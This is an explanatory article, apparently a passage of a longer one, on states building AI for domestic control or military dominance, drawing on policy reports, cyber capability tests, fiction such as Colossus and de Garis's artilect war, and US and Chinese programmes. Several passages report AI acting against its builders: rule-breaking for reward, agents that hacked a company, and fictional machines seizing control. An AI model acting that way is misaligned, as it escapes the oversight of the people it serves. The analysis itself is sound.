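# State development of AI for social control or military domination, and the risk of revolution or war

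## What does it mean for a state to build AI for control or domination?

A state builds artificial intelligence (AI) for control or domination when it develops the technology to gain power over its own population, other states, or both. Writers on the subject are concerned with a scenario in which the government openly announces the programme and its purpose. They have variously expected that the population might revolt or permanently lose the ability to revolt, and that other states might attack or race to catch up.

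The idea has entered policy discussions. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress called for a programme to acquire AI with roughly the breadth of human abilities, similar to the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*).

### Two aims and two feared outcomes

Control at home means using AI to find opponents, discourage them and stop them from organising. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) lists the suppression of dissent, propaganda and the erosion of civil liberties among the likely uses. It includes democracies among the states at risk, since power over AI systems would shift from the public to whoever runs them.

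Dominance abroad means making other states comply. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) divides it into two tiers. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence stayed intact, for instance with a cyberweapon that wrecks a country's critical infrastructure all at once. A "strategic monopoly" would also upset the nuclear balance and leave every rival at the mercy of the state that held it.

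The feared outcome at home is revolution, the overthrow of a government by mass action. In Iran in 1979, for example, strikes and street protests brought down the Shah. A coup is the seizure of a state by a small group, usually from within it, as when Chile's armed forces overthrew President Salvador Allende in 1973. The difference matters because an AI system that protects a ruler from crowds may do nothing to protect him from a general who controls access to it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that even a superhuman AI that stayed under control would threaten to disrupt the distribution of power inside the state that built it.

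The other feared outcome is war. Either aim could lead to either outcome, and history has a rough precedent for each pairing, though none of them involved AI:

- **Control at home, then revolution.** East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, kept files on millions of people. Mass protest broke the regime in 1989 anyway, and a crowd stormed the Stasi's headquarters a few weeks later.
- **Control at home, then war.** In 2011 Muammar Gaddafi's attempt to crush an uprising in Libya drew a NATO air campaign against him.
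- **Dominance abroad, then revolution.** Russia fought the First World War to keep its standing as a great power. Losses and hunger brought crowds onto the streets of Petrograd, and the monarchy fell in 1917.
- **Dominance abroad, then war.** In 1962 the Soviet Union placed nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the United States risked a nuclear war to get them out. Rendall and colleagues think that a government might run the same risk again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive lead through AI.

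The programme could also work. Then the population stays quiet and the rivals submit without a fight.

Rivals may react even to a state that means them no harm. International relations scholars call this the security dilemma. What one state does to protect itself makes others less secure, so they respond in kind. Suppose a government builds an AI system to find the flaws in its own software before an enemy does. The same system can find flaws in the enemy's software, and the enemy cannot tell which use the government intends, so it builds one too. *Converging Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) notes that today's systems have the same two uses.

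Nuclear weapons raise the stakes of that dilemma. A state has a second-strike capability if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Submarines are the standard example, because an enemy who destroyed every missile base on land would still face the missiles at sea. According to Rendall and colleagues, some analysts worry that AI could locate submarines and mobile launchers or make it possible to intercept every incoming missile. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this, arguing that countermeasures could defeat even a very advanced AI. Rendall and colleagues add that the fear alone could be dangerous, because a government that doubts its deterrent may be quick to strike in a crisis.

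### How much intelligence each aim needs

Narrow AI works only within a specific domain. For example, a program that matches faces on a station camera against a list of wanted people may do that better than any police officer, but it cannot write an arrest report.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. A single system could run surveillance cameras, write reports, draft a ministry's budget and repair its own software. People disagree about how near AGI is, partly because they define it differently. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, define it as performance equal or superior to a human's in many or all domains, while Rendall and colleagues define it as parity with the most competent humans on most tasks. In a 2023 survey that Rendall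 and colleagues cite, 2,778 experts gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Forecasts have since moved much earlier, and a few writers think AGI already exists.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly every cognitive task. Nobody has built one, but chess programs are already far better than people at one such task. The best human player has no hope of beating a good program and often cannot tell why its moves were strong. A superintelligence would outmatch people in the same way in diplomacy, engineering, persuasion and military planning.

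An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human deciding on each attack. It need not be sophisticated. Maas and colleagues point out that dozens of countries have for years defended their warships with automatic guns that shoot down incoming missiles, and that torpedoes homed in on the sound of ships as early as the Second World War. In 2023 they judged that autonomous weapons were unlikely to cause a global catastrophe soon because of the cost of making enough of them. They define a global catastrophe as at least a million deaths across several regions. They considered AI in and around nuclear forces much more dangerous.

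The two aims require different technology. A government can watch a city with narrow AI that it can buy today. A strategic monopoly probably requires superintelligence, or something close to it, and people dispute whether that is coming. FAS sorts the opinions into three camps: AI as a "mirage" of hype, AI as a powerful but "normal" technology that spreads slowly through institutions, and AI as a path to "autonomous power". Someone in the second camp can reasonably worry about surveillance while doubting that any state will disarm all the others.

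### What openness changes

When a government develops AI openly, its citizens can protest, sue, vote or refuse to work on the programme before it is finished, and rival states can spy, arm, bargain or threaten. A ruler who wants to finish before anyone reacts therefore has a reason to keep the programme secret. The United States built the atomic bomb in secret, and Japan had no warning of it before Hiroshima.

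A secret programme cannot deter anyone. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system known as the "dead hand", which could pass on the order for a nuclear strike if the country's leaders were dead. The system may have reassured Soviet commanders, but it could not discourage an American attack because the Soviet Union had not told the United States about it. Similarly, a hidden camera at home may catch a protester, but it will not keep people off the street unless they know about it. A government that wants people to obey, and not just to arrest those who don't, has to let them know that it is watching.

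A state that openly declares domination to be the purpose of its AI research can no longer pass the work off as harmless, so other states lose one excuse for doing nothing. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from "engaging in ostensibly harmless activity", and they expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Even when the purpose is declared, other states may still think the research will fail.

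However, outsiders may know a state's purpose without knowing how much progress it has made. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy, and they note that inspection regimes have worked under such conditions before. They may be right that outsiders could detect the project, but its results are harder to see. Rendall and colleagues observe that nobody can count AI the way spy satellites count missiles. Estimates of what a system can do are also often wrong.

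A recent inspection of a private company suggests how hard this could be. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, studied how much AI was speeding up research at the developer Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Anthropic had agreed to the inspection, and a government racing its enemies would presumably show less. Those enemies might then know what the government's AI programme was for but have little idea how close it was to success.

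### What AI systems could do by late 2026

The clearest public evidence concerns cyber operations. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network, hardened it and planted no route for an attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that those two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The newer Astra model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, as a state with its own models could. The safeguards do restrict ordinary users, and OpenAI's *path to astra* gives a refusal rate of 91.5% on the company's tests of attempts to trick Astra into forbidden cyber work. AI systems could also work alone on longer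 tasks. METR tracks the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by the time a human needs for them, and updated its figures on 20 November in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), relaying a report in The Information, puts the length at about a working week for GPT-6 Astra, with a doubling every 3.6 months. On persuasion, Rendall and colleagues cite Hackenburg and colleagues' *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), whose title states its finding.

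These results have limits that matter for a state seeking dominance. AISI's network had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended. Help Net Security reports that Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or that it could evade a capable security team. He still thought it "perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some British company networks unaided. In tests on real software and hardware, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model succeeded on 39% of "Hard" challenges and none of the "Elite" ones. AI's judgment also lagged. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable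 Tasks* (2026). Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data that OpenAI and Google released about their own work to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks there than extrapolations from benchmarks predict. None of these tests involved anything close to disarming a nuclear power or governing a restless population.

A lead in such abilities may not last, either. Haigh expects openly downloadable models to match Astra's cyber skills during 2027, which would make those skills available to governments without a leading laboratory of their own.

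AI that speeds up AI research could change this picture. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that a METR study found Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, though human researchers still ran the process.

### Misuse and loss of control

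The dangers described so far come from AI that does what the state tells it to do, but an AI could also act against its builders. Rendall and colleagues warn that a superintelligence with its own goals might end up ruling the state that planned to use it to rule the world. They see early signs of this in systems that knowingly break rules to get reward, and they cite the investigations into the OpenAI agents that hacked the AI company Hugging Face in 2026.

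The two dangers call for different remedies. Research that makes AI follow instructions more reliably reduces the danger of AI disobeying its ruler, but it may increase the danger of a ruler misusing AI, because a tyrant would want a perfectly obedient machine. Limits on what a government may do with AI restrain the ruler but do nothing to prevent AI from disobeying.

Aguirre (2023) argues in *Keep the Future Human* that a race for capability hinders the careful work needed to keep control of AI. Katzke and Futerman go further, arguing that superintelligence would give a state a decisive military advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, since slower growth would leave rivals time to respond. They also argue that its builders are most likely to lose control when growth is that fast. If they are right, a government cannot develop superintelligence fast enough to gain a decisive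 advantage while also taking the care needed to keep control of it.

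## How did earlier writers think such a programme would end?

People worried about rulers losing control of their machines long before anyone could build them. Between 1920 and 2008, a playwright, three novelists, a friar and two scientists described how such a programme might end, and they disagreed about who would be left in charge.

### From armed robots to a failed uprising

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot", for artificial workers of flesh and blood. A private company, not a government, builds them and sells them as cheap labour, and its director, Domin, hopes to free humanity from work. When workers revolt and smash the robots, other people give the robots guns, and the robots kill many of the rebels. Governments then buy robots as soldiers and fight more wars. Meanwhile one of the company's scientists has altered some robots to make them more human, and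 they come to resent their masters. They organise, call on robots everywhere to exterminate mankind, and spare a single man because he works with his hands as they do.

At each step somebody does what seems sensible at the time. Arming the robots protects the owners from the workers, but the robots then do both the work and the fighting, so nobody can stop them. Domin's last plan, which comes too late, is to open factories in many countries and make robots of different colours and languages, so that they would hate each other too much to unite.

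The first serious discussion of a machine for ruling people appeared in Le Monde in December 1948. Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar, was reviewing *Cybernetics*, a book published that year by the American mathematician Norbert Wiener on control and communication in animals and machines. Dubarle imagined a *machine à gouverner* (machine for governing) that would gather data on production, markets and how people usually react, treat politics as a game in the mathematical sense, and calculate the most probable result of each move. A state with such a machine would be the best-informed player and could offer everyone else a choice between immediate ruin and planned cooperation.

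Dubarle thought this arrangement could be stable if the mass of people either were too ignorant to resist a skilled player who exploited them or had enough good will to leave the decisions to a privileged few. The prospect appalled him, and he wrote that the all-powerful state of Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* was a pleasant joke by comparison.

Wiener quoted the review at length in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) and answered that the machine was far too crude to take power for itself. He feared that people might use it to increase their control over everyone else, and that leaders might govern with as little regard for human possibility as if a machine had devised their methods. He thought the variety of human behaviour protected people for the moment, because the machine could not yet account for it and could dominate only a society whose members had become nearly identical. If so,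 a ruler who wants better predictions can improve the machine or make his subjects more alike, and only the second was possible in 1950.

Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Player Piano* (1952) is about a government of this kind that has already succeeded. The United States has won another world war with factories that hardly needed workers. Engineers and managers now run the country with the help of a giant computer, EPICAC XIV, which works out how much of everything the country needs. Machines sort people by their test scores, and most of those who fail to qualify go into the army or a public works corps. They have food, houses and washing machines, but nothing useful to do.

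In Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Player Piano*, a secret society starts an uprising. Crowds take the town of Ilium and smash its machines, including useful ones, but the revolt fails in most of the country. The people of Ilium are soon cheerfully repairing a drinks machine. The leaders surrender, and one admits that he never expected to win. The rebels lose partly because the government still holds the other cities and partly because they like machines. They hate being useless, and breaking the machines gives them a purpose only for a short time.

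### Two military computers

In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), the American president hands control of the country's nuclear missiles to a computer and announces this to the world, so that enemies will know the machine will never hesitate or panic. To make the threat believable, its builders have sealed it inside a mountain where nobody can tamper with it. Colossus soon detects a Soviet counterpart called Guardian. The two computers demand a link and begin to exchange mathematics that their designers cannot follow. When the governments cut the link, the computers launch missiles until they get it back. They then join forces and rule both countries by threatening nuclear attack.

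The Americans lose control of Colossus because, to make it a good deterrent, they have built it so that no enemy can switch it off, and they cannot switch it off either. The Soviet Union has made the same choice, so neither government can help the other.

The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem imagined a military computer that refuses to cooperate. In *Golem XIV* (1981), part of which he had published in 1973, the US military spends a fortune on a series of increasingly intelligent computers to plan its strategy. Golem XIV tells the generals that it has no interest in American supremacy, and does not change its mind when threatened with dismantling. Another computer in the programme recommends universal disarmament. The military lets Golem go to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where it lectures on the failings of human beings and eventually falls silent.

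Lem's joke depends on a mind that can outplan every general also seeing that the generals' aims are petty. The philosopher Nick Bostrom disputed this in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), arguing that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. If he is right, a brilliant strategist might pursue a general's war aims indefinitely. A government would be unwise to count on Golem's indifference, whether it hopes for peace or for a weapon.

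### Hugo de Garis and the "artilect war"

The Australian computer scientist Hugo de Garis spent much of his career trying to build artificial brains. He also argued for some twenty years that success would lead to the deadliest war in history. He called a superintelligence an "artilect", short for "artificial intellect".

In *The 21st. Century Artilect*, an essay written in May 1989, de Garis (1990) expected armies to insist that they could not stop the research in case the other side built smarter "soldier robots". He thought only a world government could enforce a ban, and he doubted that one would exist in time. He foresaw a conflict on a "planetary and military scale" between people who wanted artilects and people who did not, but he did not estimate how many people it would kill.

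The estimate appears in de Garis (2001), *The Artilect War*, an early version of the book that he published in 2005. He repeated it in a 2008 paper, also called *The Artilect War*. The argument in these later works goes roughly like this:

1. Intelligent machines become the world's largest industry. People buy robots to clean, teach and keep them company, and replace them every few years with cleverer ones.
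2. Armies push even harder than companies do. The United States and China compete to be the leading power, and neither defence ministry can let the other get ahead.
3. The public sees the machines catching up with people and starts to ask where it will stop. "Cosmists" want to build artilects, some of them with religious devotion, and accept the risk that artilects will exterminate humanity. "Terrans" refuse to run that risk. A third group, the "Cyborgs", want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains, and the Terrans regard them as enemies too.
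4. Political parties form around the question. Extremists assassinate the heads of companies and burn down robot factories.
5. The Terrans decide to strike before the artilects and Cyborgs become too strong to defeat. They seize the world government in a coup and begin to kill their opponents.
6. The Cosmists have expected this and have armed themselves. The war kills billions, which de Garis calls "gigadeath".

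States matter most at the second step of de Garis's scenario, since their rivalry keeps the research going when the public would rather stop it. However, they do not fight the war, which he called a "global civil war" in an interview, Nason (2007), *Hugo de Garis*. This creates a difficulty, because the rivalry requires two hostile powers and the coup requires a single government over both. De Garis explained to Nason that a faster internet would bring all the world's media to everyone, that cultures would blend, and that a global state would follow. He also expected China to become a democracy within 10 to 15 years. It did not, and his prediction of rivalry has so far held up much better than his prediction of reconciliation.

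In the 2001 version, war comes about differently. After some disaster, perhaps a household robot poisoning its owners or soldier robots running out of control, the United Nations tries to ban machines above a safe level of intelligence. Countries that depend on the industry resist at first, but in the end probably every government adopts the Terran position. De Garis writes that if people can build artilects in their basements, democracies will have to become "more police-state like" to catch them, so in this version the attempt to stop the machines leads to social control.

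The Cosmists then escape to an asteroid, posing as a mining company, and develop a weapon to use against the Earth if anyone finds them. Either side might win the war that follows. A Terran victory would bring harsher suppression, but a new generation of Cosmists would try again, and he expected them to succeed eventually. He warned readers to treat this part as speculation.

The Terrans decide to launch a preventive attack, which is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Some strategists now discuss the same move between states. The Terrans reason that killing a few million Cosmists is better than endangering several billion people. If 8 billion people are at risk, a strike that kills 8 million saves lives on average if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.1 percentage points. But if the strike sets off a war that kills 4 billion, it has to lower that chance by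 more than 50 percentage points.

Terrans who believed de Garis's forecast would therefore have a strong reason to hold back. Some might attack anyway, because extinction would also rule out all future generations. Others might attack because they wrongly expected a quick victory. Restraint is also possible in the 2001 version, because the asteroid colony's weapon creates a balance of terror like that of the Cold War. De Garis then asks the reader to imagine that war breaks out, but does not explain why this balance fails when the Cold War one held.

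### Do past wars point to billions of deaths?

De Garis got his death toll by extending a trend. The graph in the 2008 paper shows 1 million deaths in the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second World War. A line through these figures rises to "billions" by the late 21st century.

The result depends almost entirely on the shape of the line. If the Second World War killed 75 million people, and the toll of major wars grew by a constant percentage each year between about 1810 and 1942, the rate was about 3.3%. That rate doubles the toll every 21 years and gives about 9.5 billion deaths in 2090, more than the present population of the world. A straight line between the same two dates gives about 160 million. Constant percentage growth fitted to the two world wars alone gives about 140 billion, far more people than would be alive. Three wars are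 too few to choose between these estimates.

De Garis also left out wars that do not fit. Historians commonly estimate that the Taiping Rebellion, a civil war in China from 1850 to 1864, killed 20 to 30 million people, at least as many as he gives for the First World War half a century later. The rebels were fighting for a new religion, so their war resembles one between Cosmists and Terrans more closely than any war on his graph does.

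Even a reliable trend would show only how deadly a major war would be if one happened, not that one was likely. De Garis himself had said in 1989 that a nuclear war could kill billions, so nobody needs the graph to believe that a war could be that deadly.

De Garis extrapolated computing power in the same way. He expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to lead to storage of one bit per atom by about 2020, so that a handheld machine could process 10^40 bits per second, against about 10^16 for a human brain. No such machine exists. This weakens his argument about war only a little, because machines could frighten people without being a trillion trillion times faster than them.

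### Would people form two armed camps?

De Garis relied mostly on votes he held at the end of his lectures to show that the war was likely. He asked audiences whether humanity should build artilects even though they might wipe it out. He had expected about 10% to say yes, but he reported that usually between 40% and 60% did. He thought such an even split would make the conflict more bitter.

The votes are weak evidence. People who go to a lecture on godlike machines are not typical of the public, and they had just heard from a man who wanted to build them. They could answer only yes or no, so nobody could vote to wait, to set a limit or to build something less powerful. De Garis also reports that most people were "highly ambivalent", which makes them unlikely to fight a war of extermination over the question. He was ambivalent too, and in 2001 described himself as privately a Cosmist and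 publicly a Terran.

An even split in opinion does not by itself cause a war. In 2016 British voters divided 52 to 48 on leaving the European Union, and many were furious, but neither side formed an army. De Garis compares his two camps to capitalists and communists, who had armies because they controlled states. The Terrans and Cosmists would have to acquire armies, which is why the coup is so important in the 2008 version and why the Cosmists in the 2001 version need an asteroid.

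He himself doubted the even split. His "gut feeling" in 2001 was that fear would bring most people over to the Terrans when they had to decide. A large majority could vote for a ban, as happens in his own story, and its opponents would then be a few hundred fugitives. Even without a divided public, they might still start a catastrophic war if they had a sufficiently terrible weapon.

De Garis's prediction of war also depends on AI developing slowly enough for people to take sides. He accepted that if machines went from the first signs of real intelligence to explosive growth in only a few years, there would be no debate and no war between human camps. He thought the public and governments would need five to ten years to react, and he expected them to have decades because building a brain was so hard. He guessed that even the first real achievements in making artificial brains were at least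 50 years away, which would put them after 2050. AI has since advanced faster than he expected. If the current pace continues, governments may face the decision before anything like his two parties has formed.

### What his critics said

De Garis printed some of his readers' objections in the 2001 version. One reader pointed out that humans had evolved past apes without feeling any need to exterminate them. An audience member in Melbourne thought that people and machines would gradually merge, so there would not be two sides to fight. De Garis answered that people would not all merge at the same rate, and that many parents would be horrified at the thought of altering their babies. He has a point, but people who are horrified by what other parents do to their children do not usually go to war over it.

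Other readers wanted to control the machines with an off switch or built-in rules against harming people. If that worked, the Terrans would have no reason to strike. De Garis replied that nobody could switch off a worldwide network without ruining the economy that relied on it. He also thought rules would fail because engineers would have to evolve artilects by random mutation and selection, and could not predict how the results would behave. Developers now train AI by other methods but still cannot fully predict its behaviour, so his objection to rules has held up better than most of his forecasts.

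The roboticist Hans Moravec agreed with much of this forecast but did not expect the war. Finney (1997), in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, compared his views with de Garis's. Both men expected the builders of superintelligence to leave for space. Moravec thought that their machines would leave the Earth alone for some time while they developed, whereas de Garis thought that the Terrans would pursue the builders and try to destroy them. The disagreement depends on whether distance would reassure the people who stayed behind. De Garis had concluded in 1989 that it might not, because the artilects could always come back.

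IEET's *Debate on AGI* (2009) reports that J. Storrs Hall, president of the Foresight Institute, disagreed with de Garis and argued that the rise of AI would create a utopia.

A different kind of criticism came from the study of religion. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) found that popular books on AI and robotics followed the pattern of early Jewish and Christian apocalypses: alienation from the present world, longing for a new one, and new bodies to live in it. He has since counted de Garis among the writers who fit this pattern, and de Garis himself called Cosmism a "scientific religion". The resemblance to religion does not make his prediction false, but it may explain why he found a final battle between two camps so natural.

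De Garis called a major war "almost certain" in 2001, but was less sure in a later interview with Bayley. There he rejected the idea of a war between humans and machines, and predicted sabotage, assassinations and "very possibly world war".

### Ruler, crowd, rival or machine?

The ruler wins in Dubarle's review and *Player Piano*, where the machines obey, but the machines win in *R.U.R.* and *Colossus*, where they disobey. Golem has no interest in winning. These writers disagree less about politics than about whether machines can act for themselves. Wiener agreed with Dubarle because he thought the machines of his day could not, though he might have changed his mind about better ones.

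In these writers' accounts, popular revolts never succeed for long. Čapek's workers die in their revolt, and Vonnegut's rebels hold one town briefly. De Garis gives his frightened majority the best chance, but only because it strikes early and takes over a government. Even so, he expected the Cosmists to build their superintelligent machines in the end.

No rival state defeats the state that builds the AI in any of these works. *Player Piano* comes closest to a national victory, since American automation has won a war before the story begins. In *Colossus*, the rival is just as helpless as the builder, and in de Garis's scenario its main role is to sustain funding.

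De Garis places the disaster earlier than the others do. In his scenario, people go to war over what the machines might do, so the war could happen even if the machines would have been harmless.

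## What have governments openly set out to build?

No government has explicitly said that it is building AI to subdue its own people or the rest of the world, but the United States and China have come close. The United States says it wants "dominance" in AI, and China says AI will help keep its society stable. Governments have often announced more than they could deliver, and they now depend on private companies for most of the work.

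### Strategic Computing, 1983 to 1993

*Strategic Computing* (1983), a plan by the US military's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), set out the first open programme of this kind. It proposed machines that could see, understand speech and reason. DARPA planned to prove that they worked through three military projects: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help commanders manage a battle around an aircraft carrier. It expected to spend about $600 million in the first five years, starting with $50 million in 1984 and reaching $150 million in 1986.

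DARPA wanted intelligent machines because ordinary military computers could not cope with surprises. It gave the example of a radar in a recent war that was supposed to track every aircraft it detected. The enemy owned the same radar and found a way to fool it. Four aircraft approached together, then suddenly split off in four directions, and the radar kept pointing at the middle of the group until it had lost them all. Programmers back home needed several days to fix the problem. DARPA hoped for a machine that would work out the answer during the battle.

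The plan presented the programme as defensive. It said better machines would let the United States hold off larger armies, which would make a major war less likely. But it also described future vehicles that could travel long distances and attack without human control, and it said a defence against nuclear missiles would probably depend almost completely on automated systems because people would be too slow. This could have given Soviet readers good reason to feel less safe.

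DARPA had spent about $1 billion on the programme by 1993, according to Roland and Shiman's history, *Strategic Computing* (2002). The navy received and used two planning programs. DARPA cancelled the pilot's assistant, which had yielded some useful components, and the self-driving vehicle, although researchers at Carnegie Mellon University kept developing a successor to the vehicle. Work on speech recognition met or exceeded its goals. Some people claimed that a logistics program, added later, was valuable enough in the 1991 Gulf War to justify everything DARPA had spent on AI. But nobody built the general machine intelligence that the plan had promised.

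Roland and Shiman think the programme failed because its parts never fitted together. For example, the software the vehicle needed to recognise objects in its camera images never became reliable. They contrast this with the Apollo spacecraft, whose engineers had the components they needed or knew how to get them, while DARPA was trying to schedule inventions that nobody had made yet. DARPA went through at least eight management schemes in ten years and eventually turned to building faster computers instead.

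The three military projects were also partly a way to raise money. Robert Kahn, who conceived the programme, wanted to fund research broadly and see what came of it. His boss, Robert Cooper, insisted on specific products because Congress and the armed forces would pay for those. Roland and Shiman suspect the programme was "always a triumph of packaging over substance". If so, a rival who believed the 1983 plan would have prepared for weapons the Americans were far from having.

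The Americans may themselves have been reacting to another country's promotional claims. Japan, an ally, had announced a "Fifth Generation" project to build intelligent computers, aimed largely at translating languages. Many members of Congress found this more alarming than the Soviet Union, and the project helped to win funding for an American military programme. The Japanese project did not overtake the United States either.

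### China's plan and "intelligentized" warfare

In July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*. China was to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

The plan is unusually explicit about control at home. It proposes using AI to monitor public security, warn early of serious incidents and track changes in what groups of people think and feel, so that officials can act before trouble starts. It calls AI's role in maintaining social stability irreplaceable. This resembles Dubarle's machine for governing, but the plan covers hospitals, courts, schools and traffic as well as the police. It also warns that AI could invade people's privacy and destroy jobs.

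China has met many of the plan's industrial targets. The plan called for a core AI industry worth 400 billion yuan by 2025, and a government institute estimated that the industry had already passed 500 billion by 2022, though such totals depend on which companies are counted. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba make some of the most widely used models in the world. But the best American models have generally stayed ahead, and American export controls have limited China's supply of advanced chips since 2022. The police have bought AI surveillance on a large scale, but these purchases do not show that surveillance has made society more stable.

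Another State Council policy, "AI Plus", issued in August 2025, is mostly about spreading the use of AI through the economy. It aims for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and it includes government administration among the areas to transform. A country could meet these targets without building a superintelligence.

China's military doctrine openly calls for using AI in combat. President Xi Jinping called in October 2017 for faster development of an "intelligentized" military, and a 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as on the horizon. AI is meant to find targets, coordinate swarms of drones and help commanders decide faster than the enemy. Some Chinese officers have written about a point at which battles become too fast for people to direct.

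Outsiders know much less about what the doctrine has produced. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, the armed forces displayed uncrewed aircraft, underwater drones and four-legged robots, but observers cannot tell from a parade whether a drone can choose its own targets or only follow a remote operator. They also have no recent combat record to judge by, because China has not fought a major war since 1979.

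### Putin's remark

President Vladimir Putin told Russian students in September 2017 that whoever became the leader in AI would become the ruler of the world. In the same talk he said that nobody should have a monopoly, and that if Russia took the lead it would share its knowledge with other countries, as it did with nuclear technology. He may not have meant the promise, but the full remark sounds more like a warning about other people's AI than a declaration of Russia's own plans, which is how people often quote it.

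Russia adopted a national AI strategy in 2019 and updated it in 2024. It has used AI in drones in Ukraine, but it has not produced a model that competes with the best American or Chinese ones. Of the statements discussed here, Putin's is the most famous relative to the size of the programme behind it.

### A Manhattan Project for AGI?

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2024 proposal comes closest to an open bid for decisive AI. It asked Congress for a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as Rendall and colleagues quote it. The comparison with the Manhattan Project is loose, because in the 1940s the US government owned the bomb factories and everything they produced. The commission instead suggested that the government become a customer of leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, giving them long-term contracts and top priority for their supplies.

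In November 2025, President Donald Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme to build AI for scientific research. His order, too, compared the programme's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. But its stated purpose is to speed up discoveries using the government's laboratories and data, and it does not set AGI as a goal.

The administration's language about AI in general is much bolder. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published under the heading "Winning the Race", opens with Trump calling for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Most of the plan is about industry and trade. According to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*, the plan gives the government three immediate tasks: speeding up innovation, building infrastructure and getting other countries to adopt American technology.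 "Dominance" here partly means market share, though a foreign defence ministry might interpret it differently.

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out a strategy for the Defense Department, which the administration also calls the Department of War, to build an "AI-first" force. The strategy lists seven leading projects, including drone swarms and AI agents that help plan battles. Hegseth argues in it that moving too slowly is riskier than using imperfectly aligned AI, meaning AI that does not reliably do what its users intend. His position lends weight to Katzke and Futerman's warning that a race makes builders careless.

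The department asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in the 2026 fiscal year, most of it for uncrewed aircraft. It spends far less on general AI models. In July 2025 it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four American companies, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, an analysis for Congress. If it paid all four in full, the total would be $800 million, which is less than DARPA spent on Strategic Computing even before adjusting for inflation.

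Funded projects have not always delivered on time. In 2023 the US Department of Defense announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones and boats by August 2025. By that deadline it reportedly had only hundreds.

### How governments get AI from companies

DARPA paid people to invent new technology. Companies now build most of the leading AI models with private money and sell them to millions of customers, including governments. A government that wants these models for itself can buy them, influence the companies that make them, or force those companies to cooperate.

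China has steered its companies from the start. In 2017 it named "national champions" for particular fields, such as Baidu for self-driving cars and Alibaba for city management. It can also compel companies to help, since a law passed that year requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work. A Chinese company that refused to work with the army would have little chance of winning a lawsuit against it.

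The US government directs AI development less forcefully. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that lets federal agencies examine the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before release. Newsday (2026) reports that developers can decline, and that Trump had put off signing a similar policy less than two weeks earlier because he feared it would weaken America's lead. The review period was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

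The order is public, but in September the detailed rules for these reviews were not, so citizens could know that the programme existed but not what officials were allowed to do with it. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), organised by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, asked Trump to publish the rules. The signatories were uneasy about a confidential process that gave the government early access to new models.

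### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The American government has also tried coercion. Anthropic was one of the four companies with a contract in 2025, and Harris and Cho write that its Claude models had reportedly been used for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic asked to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

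The company objected to mass domestic surveillance in principle, calling it "a violation of fundamental rights". It said today's models are not "reliable enough" for autonomous weapons and would endanger soldiers and civilians, so a better model might remove that objection.

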